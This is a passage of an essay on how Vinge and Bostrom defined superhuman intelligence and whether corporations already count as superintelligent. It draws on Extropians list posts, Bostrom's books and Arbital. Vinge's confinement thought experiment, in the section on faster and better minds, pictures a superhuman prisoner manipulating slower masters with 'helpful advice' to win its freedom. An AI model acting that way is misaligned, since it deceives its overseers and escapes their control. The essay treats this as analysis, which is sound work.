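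The deciding factor seems to be whether the person can think with the machine's results or only receives them as messages. Vinge's 1998 description of a superhuman with extraordinary intuition is more helpful here than the word "intimate". If a mathematician simply sees that a conjecture is false because a device in her head has checked a billion cases, we would naturally say that she knows it herself, but if the device printed a report, we would say that it found the answer and gave it to her.

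This has a limit. In 2010 Vinge paraphrased a suggestion by the novelist David Brin that computers might become a "neo-neocortex", an extra outer layer of the brain that supplies processing power while the organic part supplies desires and goals. A person who contributes only wishes is in much the same position as the clerk, however fast her connection to the computer. One could test for this by replacing her with someone of ordinary ability. If the combination performs just as well, the intelligence is in the machine.

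Chess offers a practical version of the test. In 1993, when programs could already beat almost everyone, Vinge proposed that some tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer, to see whether they could do better together than either could alone. He noted in 2003 that the grandmaster Garry Kasparov had since developed matches between computer-assisted players. He had also found that Good's 1965 paper proposed such teams and treated a partnership of people and machines as a possible step towards the ultraintelligent machine. If a team beats both the best player and the best program, the person must be adding something. Whether to call that person superhuman would still be up to whoever applies Vinge's criterion, because it includes the word "reasonably".

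### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity while arguing that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Three years for the prisoner would last about a minute and a half for the masters. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He called this fast thinking weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, though he found it hard to say exactly what it would be like.

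Vinge illustrated the profound difference between a faster mind and a better kind of mind by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, because the dog would only have more of the kinds of thoughts it can already have. A very fast human might likewise never see what would be obvious to a better kind of mind.

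The analogy with a sped-up dog is weaker than it looks, because Hanson's point about goldfish and abstract thought applies to dogs too. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Dogs cannot work out how to do that, but a fast human could study brains and design improvements to them, so weak superhumanity might lead to the strong kind. But speed would not help much with research that happens outside the mind. A month-long experiment would seem to last more than 80,000 years to someone who thought a million times faster, and Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

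Whether a faster mind passes the smartest-human test depends on the task. An upload of an average person, running a million times faster, would beat the cleverest person alive at any mental work that an average person could eventually finish, but it might never solve a problem that an average person could not solve given unlimited time. An upload of von Neumann would match his insight and far exceed his output. Chalmers would not count the extra speed as extra intelligence. Vinge did, but in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list on 16 September, he wrote that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", though to the outside world a form of superhumanity would exist.

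Vinge still thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than that of speech. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem. It is doubtful whether an enhanced person who could do all this would still be one person.

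### The easier road and the 1998 odds

Vinge thought it "very likely" in 1993 that amplification would be a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems had already been solved in humans, so it should be easier to build on what people are than to work out what they are and then build machines with all the same qualities. He mentioned A. G. Cairns-Smith's conjecture that life began as an adjunct to more primitive systems based on crystal growth and later outgrew them.

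Vinge's own remarks about interfaces weaken this argument. To connect a machine to the optic nerve, engineers would need to know the fine structure of vision and place "an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision". They may avoid reproducing the brain by building on it, but they still have to understand the part of it that the device connects to.

By 1998 he ranked amplification lower. In the message of 16 September he separated hard takeoffs from soft ones. As he later defined them, a hard takeoff is a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, and a soft one takes decades or longer. He then listed the outcomes on which he would bet, while calling the exercise "really foolish":

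1. a very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, made up of great numbers of small connected processors;
2. no singularity, because people fail to manage the complexity of software;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with Metaman, Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as a single superorganism, which someone at a 1982 conference thought had arrived centuries ago.

The named outcomes do not include a conventional AI project, although Vinge gave AI a high possibility of a hard takeoff. He agreed that amplification might develop slowly, but thought it might be explosive once it happened and could emerge from research that seemed irrelevant to the public. The ranking is hard to reconcile with the claim that amplification is a much easier route. The most likely explanation is that he had changed his mind, because he wrote that distributed systems had impressed him a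 great deal since 1993. He also warned the commentators that his conjectures were not consistent with one another.

### Hanson's complaint

The same message reduced Vinge's position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was his softened claim that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. He added that this did not restrict what the world would be like afterwards.

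Hanson replied about half an hour later with "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold a discussion together. It now seemed to him that by "singularity" Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The dramatic forecasts about timing and speed were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. Some of Vinge's supporters also wanted more detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another commentator, thought Vinge was right but said, in a passage that Hanson (1998) quoted in a separate post, that debate could not begin until somebody added a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge.

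The complaint is a fair criticism of Vinge's forecasts. But a definition has to let people tell whether the singularity has arrived, and Vinge was vague about this, which Hanson did not pursue. Neither claim indicates what would show that a mind was superhuman. Vinge even described one outcome as a singularity that "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)".

Vinge named some symptoms of an approaching singularity in his replies to the commentators. Technology would cause lasting unemployment instead of merely moving jobs to new sectors. The most effective research groups would not be crippled by shortages of scientists and engineers. The builders of very large systems would give up deterministic software engineering for unpredictable methods modelled on biology. All of this could happen without any mind surpassing the cleverest person. Vinge said in 1993, and again in 2010, that he would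 be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but people who disagree about what counts as superhuman could also disagree about whether he was right.

### What the enhanced person would see

Michael Lorrey, another participant in the debate, argued that the singularity is only the horizon of a person's view of the future. He reasoned that if people grow more intelligent as they approach it, they will also see further ahead. They would continue to think of themselves as human, keep the word "superhuman" for whatever is still to come, and never reach the singularity. In a message on 19 September, Vinge conceded that a person who became greater than human would regard the singularity "more properly as a horizon".

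Vinge still preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He thought "horizon" sounded like earlier technical changes, to which people had been able to adapt, whereas this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. "Horizon" also implies that the person who arrives is the same one who set out. One could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but the change is so large that the description no longer seems appropriate. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, Kelly (2010) asked him whether a zygote dies to become a person. Vinge compared a person's essence to indigo dye, which looks black in a thimble and still turns a bathtub of water fairly blue.

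The concession would be serious if unpredictability defined the singularity, because a woman who became superhuman in small steps could then pass through one in her neighbours' eyes but not in her own. A definition based on intelligence avoids this if the baseline stays fixed. Vinge set such a baseline in his 2005 talk by referring to intellect that surpasses "present-day humans", so the standard does not recede in the way Lorrey described. Whether or not she is still the same person, technology has produced someone of greater-than-human intelligence.

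Vinge observed in 2010 that many enthusiasts saw intelligence amplification as a "safe and comforting path", because people who kept getting smarter might find the singularity as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions. He doubted that extreme amplification would be especially safe if it happened abruptly, since "we humans are naturally bloody-minded", though it might also come gradually.

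Vinge already had this doubt in 1993, when he hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI but concluded only that it might give people more options. A reader of his draft pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. In 2005 he credited a similar argument to his friend Mike Gannis, and recommended public research and the widest possible access to reduce the danger. He also thought amplification might let researchers keep up with events near the runaway, and so keep some control over them.

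## Bostrom's superintelligence: the best human brains as the measure, companies left out

Vinge let machines, networks and enhanced people count as superhuman, but gave no standard for telling when one of them was. Bostrom offered one in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1998 paper that makes the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include social skills, wisdom and creativity in science, and he adds that companies and the scientific community don't qualify as superintelligences. He changed the wording of the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and an organisation could in principle meet the new version.

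### What the 1998 wording requires

"The best human brains" sets a smartest-human test, and "in practically every field" suggests the demanding version, which compares the candidate with the best person in each field. "Practically" is weaker than Good's "all", so a machine could lack one obscure human skill and still qualify. Bostrom also names wisdom and social skills, so a system that proved theorems better than anyone but could not calm an angry customer would fall short.

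Bostrom leaves open the physical form of a superintelligence. He lists a single computer, a network of them and brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and allows for anything else that would do the job. He also leaves open whether it is conscious, whereas Vinge's machines and networks had to be awake.

A person with an altered brain is not on the list, but the definition does not exclude her. Her main difficulty would be breadth. In the comments on *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the 2014 book, one participant imagines a person three standard deviations above von Neumann in general intelligence. Given time, she might master any field better than anyone else, but she could not be an expert in all of them at once. Suppose there are 200 fields and the best people need ten years to master one. A 50-year career would give her three months for each, so she would have to learn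 40 times as fast as they do and forget nothing.

She qualifies more easily if "smarter" refers to aptitude rather than acquired knowledge. The 1998 wording permits that reading, but Bostrom judges companies by how they "perform". Someone who has never studied law performs worse at it than a good lawyer, however quickly they could learn it.

Unlike his definition, Bostrom's forecast ignores the difference between the best brains and ordinary ones. It depends on the computing power of a human brain. He multiplied the numbers of neurons, synapses and signals to get an upper bound of about 10^17 operations per second, while the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10^14 based on the retina. Any difference between an average brain and an outstanding one would be negligible compared with that thousandfold gap. Bostrom's 2014 book (quoted on organism.earth) says that, on a less parochial view, a dumb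 person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds". *Superintelligence*, a critical review of the book by the AI researcher Goertzel (2015), agrees that Einstein and the village idiot are alike compared with a mouse.

If they are right, the choice between the average person and the best one hardly affects when a machine passes the test, as Good's guesses about cost also implied. The choice matters much more for enhanced people, who start at the human level and might stop only a little above it.

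### Companies and conversation

Bostrom grants that companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he excludes them for two reasons, either of which would be enough alone. They "are not intellects", and in many fields they do much worse than a single human brain. His example is that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

The example suits the scientific community better than a company, because one can telephone a company. But the caller mostly hears the thinking of the employee who answers. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, makes a similar point about a thief who takes chewing gum from Target, the American retailer. An employee can react as fast as anyone, but the organisation does no extra problem-solving at that moment. It did that work months or years earlier, when it set up procedures and incentives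 so that someone would be there and ready. A company's fast answers therefore come from one person with some preparation, and its considered answers are slow, so it is not much better at conversation than the best human talkers.

Still, slowness seems a poor reason for denying that something is superintelligent. A machine might take a day over each reply but give better replies than anyone on every subject. It could not hold a real-time conversation and would be useless in an emergency, but most people would probably call it superintelligent. The phrase "practically every field" allows for a few such failures. For Bostrom's argument to work, conversation has to be one example of many fields in which organisations do badly, and he names no others. Plausible ones include improvising comedy and writing a novel in a single voice.

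Some people are trying to remove the obstacle. Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, observes that large groups have mostly pooled their intelligence through polls, surveys and prediction markets, which work for forecasts and multiple-choice questions but not for open-ended problems. VentureBeat's *Can we use generative AI to build a global hive mind?* describes a plan to connect large groups through AI so they can deliberate in real time. Both pieces promote technology that their author develops, so they are better evidence that people are attempting this than that it works.

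Suppose it worked, and a company of 10,000 people could give a single answer to any question within a second or two, drawing on what all of them knew. Bostrom's example would no longer apply. His argument from performance would still exclude the company if it did worse than a single brain in many other fields, or if it did better in most of them but not *much* better. But better communications could improve how organisations perform in those fields too. Only the claim that a company is not an intellect could exclude it permanently.

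### What an intellect has to be

Bostrom doesn't define "intellect", but what he counts as one narrows down what he can mean. An intellect need not be conscious or made of any particular material, and it can be spread across networked computers. He considers brain simulations distributed over the Internet, after describing a project that hoped to recruit a hundred thousand volunteers to lend computing power through a screen saver. A simulated brain spread over a hundred thousand homes would presumably be an intellect, so it is hard to see why a company with a hundred thousand employees would not be one too.

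The employees think for themselves and the volunteers' computers don't, but that doesn't seem like a reason to exclude companies. If every computer in an ensemble ran its own AI of human ability, and together they outdid every human at everything, most people would still call the ensemble a superintelligence.

Perhaps the difference is where the ideas occur. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, writes that all our inventions, philosophical ideas and scientific theories have passed through "the birth canal of the human intellect". On this view, a company only arranges the thinking its members do. But in his 1998 paper he mentions that producing a new chip took about 400 engineers. Each step in the design passed through somebody's brain, but quite possibly nobody understood the entire chip in detail. The finished design may then have existed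 only in the company's files and, in parts, in the engineers' heads.

In an interview with strategy+business, the management scholar Thomas Malone defines collective intelligence as groups of individuals "acting together in ways that seem intelligent", and gives armies, companies, countries and families as examples. This is a low bar, since a family that plans a holiday sensibly would meet it. Bostrom could agree that all these groups behave intelligently and still deny that any of them is an intellect.

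The most plausible requirement for being an intellect is unity. When Bostrom's 2014 book discusses whether the Internet might "wake up", it contrasts a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" with a "unified super-intellect", in another passage reproduced on organism.earth. Unlike a brain, a company is a loose assembly of minds that exchange information by speech and writing. But integration comes in degrees, as bandwidth does in Vinge's speculation about telling self from others, and Bostrom's 1998 paper sets no threshold. This requirement also makes his two reasons for excluding companies less independent than they look. If a company's 10,000 members became unified enough to converse as one, the company would be more like an intellect, and the main example of its poor performance would no longer apply.

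### The wording of 2014

The 2014 book's general definition of a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition no longer mentions the best human brains, and "humans" could mean average people, the best people or humanity as a whole. It also omits the three named fields, and the book doesn't specify whose interest decides which domains count. "Cognitive performance" has replaced "smarter", which makes it harder to count the enhanced woman who could learn any field but has not yet done so.

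Bostrom still used the smartest-human test. In a Gresham College lecture on the dangers of AI, Wilks (2019) quotes a second wording from the book, in which superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general cognitive domains. Wilks notes that Bostrom concedes this is vague. He explains that the definition has to cover many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

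The word "current" is a useful addition because the 1998 phrase, "the best human brains", doesn't specify a period. "Current" sets the baseline in the early twenty-first century, much as Vinge's "present-day humans" did in 2005, so enhanced people don't raise the level they have to exceed.

The book also describes three forms of superintelligence, two of which resemble Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. A *speed superintelligence* does what a person can do, but faster. Bostrom's example is an upload running ten thousand times as fast as a brain, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon (four years divided by ten thousand is about three and a half hours). A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

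The third form, *collective superintelligence*, has no counterpart in Vinge's pair. It is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". It is best at work that its members can divide up and do at the same time. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the Internet ten times as fast, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

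| Definition | What can qualify | What it must beat | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | An intellect | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| 2014, general | An intellect | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| 2014, second wording | Intellects | The best current human minds | Many very general cognitive domains |
| 2014, collective | A system of many smaller intellects | Any current cognitive system | Many very general domains |

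A collective can improve by adding members or by organising them better, but it is uncertain how much extra members help. One participant in the reading group claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists probably rose. That would mean the added scientists had produced almost no increase in the total. He gave no data, and others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. One of them, who had worked on graphene (carbon one atom thick), said each publishable experiment was far harder than the last. On either account, making the scientific community much larger would not necessarily make it much more capable.

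### Enhanced people and organisations as paths

The book lists five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (which produces uploads), the enhancement of biological brains, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*'s summary of the chapter, Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He expects much less from brain–computer interfaces, because implants carry serious health risks, existing channels such as the eyes are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere, which was roughly Vinge's worry about the optic nerve. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because every brain represents concepts in its own way. Organisations might advance through better communication, better incentives and less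 bureaucratic failure.

Calling human enhancement a path to superintelligence can mean that enhanced people might be superintelligent themselves, or that they might be clever enough to build a machine that is. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* uses the second meaning. It describes enhanced people, along with better institutions, as perhaps the most attractive route to *machine* superintelligence, and says that no biological brain could keep up with the machines, however much it was enhanced.

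The book supports both readings. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even though they are directly good at different tasks. This is a reason to care less about which form arrives first, but it doesn't make the forms equivalent when defining superintelligence. Being able to build a superintelligence can't be enough to count as one, because the engineers who built the first would then count too.

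### Two thresholds for one word

The collective definition drops both reasons Bostrom gave in 1998 for leaving companies out. It applies to a "system", which need not be an intellect, and it requires superiority in many very general domains instead of practically every field, so a collective could be very bad at conversation and still qualify. It could also qualify without general wisdom, which Bostrom required in 1998 and later described as the ability to get the important things approximately right. In his 2014 book, he writes that a society with greater collective intelligence is not necessarily wiser.

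To count as superintelligent, a collective has to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, including existing companies and scientific communities. No present-day organisation can qualify, because it would have to outperform itself.

The result is odd when we compare different kinds of candidates. Suppose we could score general problem-solving, that the best person scores 100 and the best existing organisation 1,000, and that four times the best person's score is high enough. An AI that scores 400 is a superintelligence under the general definition. A new organisation that also scores 400 is not a collective superintelligence, and neither is the existing one at 1,000, although it solves problems far better than the AI. Whether either organisation satisfies the general definition again depends on whether it is an intellect.

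A commenter in the *Superintelligence 5* reading group quoted Bostrom's statement that the threshold for collectives is "indexed to the performance levels of the present", and his remark that modern humanity might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when early humans lived. The commenter found it strange that the threshold should move with time and differ between kinds of entity. If something special is supposed to happen when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one would at first expect something similar when an organisation reaches it. A concept that sets different levels for the two can't easily support that sort of prediction.

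Another participant replied that the definitions were rough and that Bostrom was mainly concerned with something other than humanity that could quickly become more powerful than everyone else combined. Existing organisations are unlikely to do that, so it mattered little to him whether they technically counted. This is probably a fair account of the book's priorities. It explains why Bostrom could tolerate the inconsistency but doesn't resolve it, and it makes whether something counts as superintelligent depend partly on how dangerous it is.

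Bostrom's other wording refers to the best current human *minds*, which seems to mean individuals. That counts against reconciling the definitions by taking "humans" in the general one to mean humanity as a whole. On that reading, every candidate would have to beat the best that people can do together, and the AI at 400 would fail too. AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent?* keeps the three forms and accepts corporations as superintelligent only "in a limited sense".

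The simplest fix is to compare collectives, like machines, with the best individual minds, and to use the word "collective" only to describe how a candidate is built. Bostrom's higher threshold would then no longer exclude today's companies automatically. Anyone who wanted to exclude them would have to show either that they fall short of the best people in too many domains or that they lack the unity of an intellect.

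## The argument that corporations already meet the definition

If today's organisations can qualify without outperforming themselves, some may already be greater-than-human intelligences, and the singularity may already have happened. Damien Sullivan argued for this in "Singularity: been there, done that", a post to the Extropians list on 13 September 1998 that Finney and colleagues include in their selection.

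Sullivan began with Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which physical conditions vary across the galaxy. Civilisations in the most favoured regions can link computers and people more tightly, so they make goods that others can't produce even when they understand them. Sullivan thought the West already had a similar advantage over the rest of the world, for cultural rather than physical reasons. Its people were much like people elsewhere, but mass literacy, general trust, reliable contracts, secure property and a working price system let them form companies for projects "exceeding anyone's grasp".

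Sullivan cited the products such companies make. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he concluded that people could already produce superintelligences. In his account, markets assemble these superintelligences and take them apart again. For example, one enormous structure formed to reach the Moon and dissolved when it proved impossible to support. Sullivan granted that such a structure has no superhuman consciousness, but argued that its human chief executive "makes decisions based on superhuman levels of prior processing". This closely resembles Vinge's superhuman whose intuition rested on a vast amount of unconscious work.

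Sullivan also thought direct links between brains would be revolutionary for individuals and might redefine what it means to be human. For groups, he expected cheaper training, a better match between thinkers and tasks, and perhaps more honesty, but the same type of process the West already had. He did not expect linked minds to stop making the stupid mistakes that companies make, since the parts of a single brain are already directly linked and people still use malapropisms and contradict themselves.

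The weak point in the argument is the inference that if no one person understands a 747, some larger mind does. No termite understands its mound, but few people conclude that the colony does. Hanson's 1998 comment on Vinge partly fills this gap. He observed that groups of people already understand things that no one person does, and manage systems too complex for any one person to manage. If someone proposes a heavier engine for the 747, Boeing can work out the effect on the wing, the landing gear and the price by passing the question round its departments. That seems a reasonable sense in which the company understands its aircraft.

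Vinge had predicted that progress would level off without superhuman minds. Hanson replied that individuals may be limited in the complexity they can handle, but humanity as a whole is not. He agreed with Sullivan about what groups can do, but he concluded that progress can continue without superhuman minds, whereas Sullivan concluded that such minds exist.

### Metaman and the gentle takeoff

Vinge took one version of the idea seriously. Three days after Sullivan's post, he wrote that the Metaman scenario, in which humanity and its technology form a single superorganism, had become much more plausible to him and would probably mean a very "gentle" takeoff. He added that an audience member at AAAI-82, a 1982 AI conference, had figured that this version happened centuries ago. The objection is therefore about as old as the term "technological singularity", which Vinge said he first used at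 a panel that same year.

Vinge reported the remark without answering it. But he ranked Metaman among the outcomes still to come, so he needed a way to distinguish the future superorganism from the one that already existed in 1982, or in 1700. Faster communication and more computing power are obvious candidates, but he didn't say how much of either would be enough. A gradual process can cross a threshold, as a growing child passes five feet on a particular day, but only if there is a scale to measure it on. Without one, anyone who wants to date a gentle takeoff has to look for the time when human life changed most.

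### Later essays on corporations as artificial intelligences

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution and considers it over by the end of 1918. He finds all the usual signs in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, human life changed in profound and disorienting ways, people fused with machines, and vast systems for processing information appeared, which he identifies as the market and modern bureaucracy.

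Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is hard to dismiss as history. It covers two of the three claims Bostrom separated, fast change and unpredictability, but not superintelligence, because Shalizi describes markets and bureaucracies as ceaselessly calculating but "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". His post therefore supports a past singularity only for readers who define the event by its upheaval, and they may still disagree about when it happened. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who reprints the post, divides the same transformation into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010, so on his dates it lasted 92 years longer than Shalizi thought.

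The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) writes that two distinct kinds of intelligent beings inhabit the planet, individual humans and corporate entities, and that the urgent task is to define the rights and responsibilities of both. He considers the risks people associate with the singularity very small. But an intelligent agent, such as a dog, can be less intelligent than a person, so his description doesn't settle whether companies are smarter than humans.

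The same is true of the best-known version, by the novelist Charles Stross. His *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of a December 2017 talk, describes corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" that people developed between 1553 and 1844, when a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. They are artificial, they pursue goals, and they replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever a company's other goals, it must bring in revenue to survive. Stross compares this to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He discusses corporations' goals and how they escape regulation, but he never argues that they outthink people, and he rejects the singularity as an explanation for anything.

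Another novelist, Ted Chiang, comes close to denying that corporations are clever. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he argues that the AI in such stories lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and that corporations already lack it. In passages quoted in Alexander's critical reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Chiang suggests that technology billionaires imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they were ruthless in business themselves. If he is right, a company resembles the feared machine in its single-mindedness, but not necessarily in its ability. A company without insight would also fail Bostrom's 1998 definition, which requires wisdom.

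Chiang later made an argument much closer to Sullivan's. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay excerpted by Brain Networks Laboratory (2021), he argues that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. People invent cognitive tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, and use them to invent more powerful ones. This process has the same structure as Good's intelligence explosion, but Chiang says that people "aren't more intelligent than we used to be". He uses the history of civilisation as a reason to doubt the singularity, whereas Sullivan used it as evidence that the singularity had occurred.

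Of these later texts, only the blog post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes Sullivan's full claim. Its author counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. He argues that organisations are intelligent because they have preferences, which economists routinely model, and great power to satisfy them. He also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, that organisations are less versatile than humans. Whether that objection succeeds depends on which tasks an organisation can do better than its members.

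### A grandmaster and an airliner

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed much of the AI material, sorts tasks by whether many people can work on them in parallel. Its example of a task they can't divide is a game of Go in 2010, before programs could beat the best players. A company the size of Microsoft could find its strongest player, but it would not play much better than that person and would lose to the world champion. But Boeing can almost certainly design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could.

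Chess shows how little a firm's size helps. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available points. If a firm's best player is rated 2500 and the champion 2850, the firm can expect about 12% of the points. Ten thousand more employees would not change this unless one of them played better or gave useful advice. The firm could hire the champion, but it would then only match the best human.

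Both Arbital and the AI-safety educator Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, cite the match between Garry Kasparov and "the World", in which people all over the Internet cooperated against him and lost. It was a single game, and the World's players were volunteers who had to agree on each move, so it is weak evidence of how a well-run team of grandmasters would do. But it shows that a team doesn't automatically get stronger as more people join.

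Designing an airliner is different because nobody could do it alone. If the design takes 50,000 years of engineering work and a career lasts 40 years, one engineer can do 0.08% of it, however brilliant she is. She mainly lacks time. Given 50,000 years and a perfect memory, she might design a better aircraft than the company, since no information would be lost between departments. Miles therefore says that specialisation makes a group superhumanly broad but not superhumanly high in intelligence. Much of the company's advantage would also not count on Chalmers's view that speed is not intelligence. This seems too strict for the smartest-human test, because the test compares a candidate with people as they are, and Boeing can design an airliner when no actual person can do so alone.

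The company therefore surpasses every individual at designing airliners but at best equals the strongest player at chess. That fails Good's definition, which requires superiority in every activity. Under Bostrom's "practically every field", the result depends on how many fields resemble airliner design. Arbital groups corporate strategy with Go and observes that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. AISafety.info adds that ten thousand average physicists are no substitute for an exceptional one in inventing general relativity. Vinge's 1993 wording doesn't list fields, so Sullivan could cite the 747 and ignore chess. Metaman would have the same problem as the company, because humanity includes its best chess player but can't easily play better than she does.

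### What a group gains from many suggestions

A group can still do better than its typical member at a task that can't be divided among its members, if everyone proposes an answer and the group picks the best. Miles simulated this by giving each person's ideas an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. He reported that the best idea averaged about 107 in a group of two, 125 in a group of a hundred and 135 in a group of a thousand.

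Those figures are too low for the spread he states. A standard deviation of 20 gives averages of about 111, 150 and 165. His conclusion still holds because the returns diminish quickly. The first hundred people add 50 points, and the next nine hundred add only 15. In the same model, it would take about two million ordinary people to match one person whose ideas averaged 200, and all seven billion people on Earth would reach only about 228.

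Miles gives two reasons why even this is generous to companies. First, people who work on the same problem tend to have similar ideas, so extra suggestions add less than the model assumes. Second, somebody has to recognise the best idea, so a company's strategy can be only as good as the ideas its decision-makers can appreciate. He cites move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator took the move for a mistake, but Miles credits it with winning the game. If an employee had suggested that move to a company playing Go, her managers would almost certainly have rejected it.

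However, evaluating an idea is sometimes much easier than inventing one. Checking a mathematical proof can take an afternoon when finding it took years, so an organisation working on such problems can make good use of ideas its managers could never have had.

### Coordination and delay

Large groups also lose information. *The UFAI among us*, a short post that calls corporations AIs with people as components, says they are good at passing information down a hierarchy, poor at passing it up, and even worse at adding up small correlations. In a firm with 10,000 staff at the bottom and ten people under each manager, a message needs four steps to reach the top. If each step loses half the content, about 6% arrives. If a thousand clerks each notice one odd complaint and none thinks it worth reporting, nobody sees the pattern.

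Markets partly avoid this, which helps Sullivan's argument because he saw the market as the larger system from which firms form. Arbital describes the share prices of large companies as efficient, meaning that they are very hard to improve on as predictions. It says the companies themselves are not efficient, because a share price often falls after a company does something stupid. In those cases, the traders have collectively judged the decision better than the people who made it. But a share price only estimates what a company is worth, and nobody has found a comparable way to combine many people's judgment into a good plan. Arbital notes that very few companies use internal prediction markets, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

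Delay is a separate problem. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to deal with any one thing. A disk sent by post can carry more data per day than a dial-up connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Companies similarly get through enormous amounts of work, but they can't react faster than the people in them and usually react more slowly. Bostrom's conversation example showed that slowness alone is a poor reason to deny that something is intelligent, but Miles thinks it still matters because it lets governments keep up with companies and control them.

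One reader of the AISafety.info article replied that these limits might come from poor organisation, and that many human-level minds could in principle interact so that together they emulated a greater one. The second claim is correct, since enough clerks with pencils could carry out any computer program by hand. But Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10^14 operations per second, so ten thousand clerks each doing one operation per second would need more than 300 years to reproduce one second of its activity. An organisation could in principle be a superhuman mind, but no existing company works like that.

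### Whether a firm can redesign itself

Sullivan called firms "self-modifying", and they do reorganise, retrain their staff and buy better computers. Arbital answers that a company's intelligence lies almost entirely in its people, whose brains it can't rewrite. Companies that try to improve their own thinking tend to end up with more bureaucracy, not "genetic engineering of better executives or an intelligence explosion".

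This is a strong reply to anyone who expects companies to start an intelligence explosion by reorganising themselves. It is a much weaker argument about definitions, because a mind could surpass every human without being able to improve itself. A person with an enhanced brain might be such a mind. Anyone who excludes companies for this reason has added self-improvement to the definition, and must then exclude that person too.

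Companies do have an indirect route, because they can design machines. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to outdo whoever built it. If a company built it, the company's failure to improve its own staff would make no difference. The company, Sullivan's superintelligence, would then be the predecessor of Good's machine.

### A company of AI agents

Miles leaves companies' use of AI out of his comparison because it would make the problem recursive. But by 2016 people were discussing automating corporations themselves, not only their workers (Alexander, 2016, *Ascended Economy?*). If AI agents did most of a company's work, several of the objections to human companies would lose their force.

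Speed is the clearest case. A human company takes twenty days to make a decision that needs twenty consecutive one-day steps. AI agents working fifty times as fast would take less than ten hours. If people still had to approve two of the steps, at a day each, the decision would take about 2.4 days, which is only eight or nine times faster than before. A company made mostly of AI agents could therefore remain slow as long as people still did part of the work.

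Communication would also improve. Arbital lists several advantages an AI could have over a corporation, including running perfectly coordinated copies of itself and solving problems that need one big brain with high internal bandwidth. If the agents exchanged information as freely as the parts of a brain do, it would be hard to maintain that the company was not an intellect. That claim was the more durable of Bostrom's two reasons for excluding companies.

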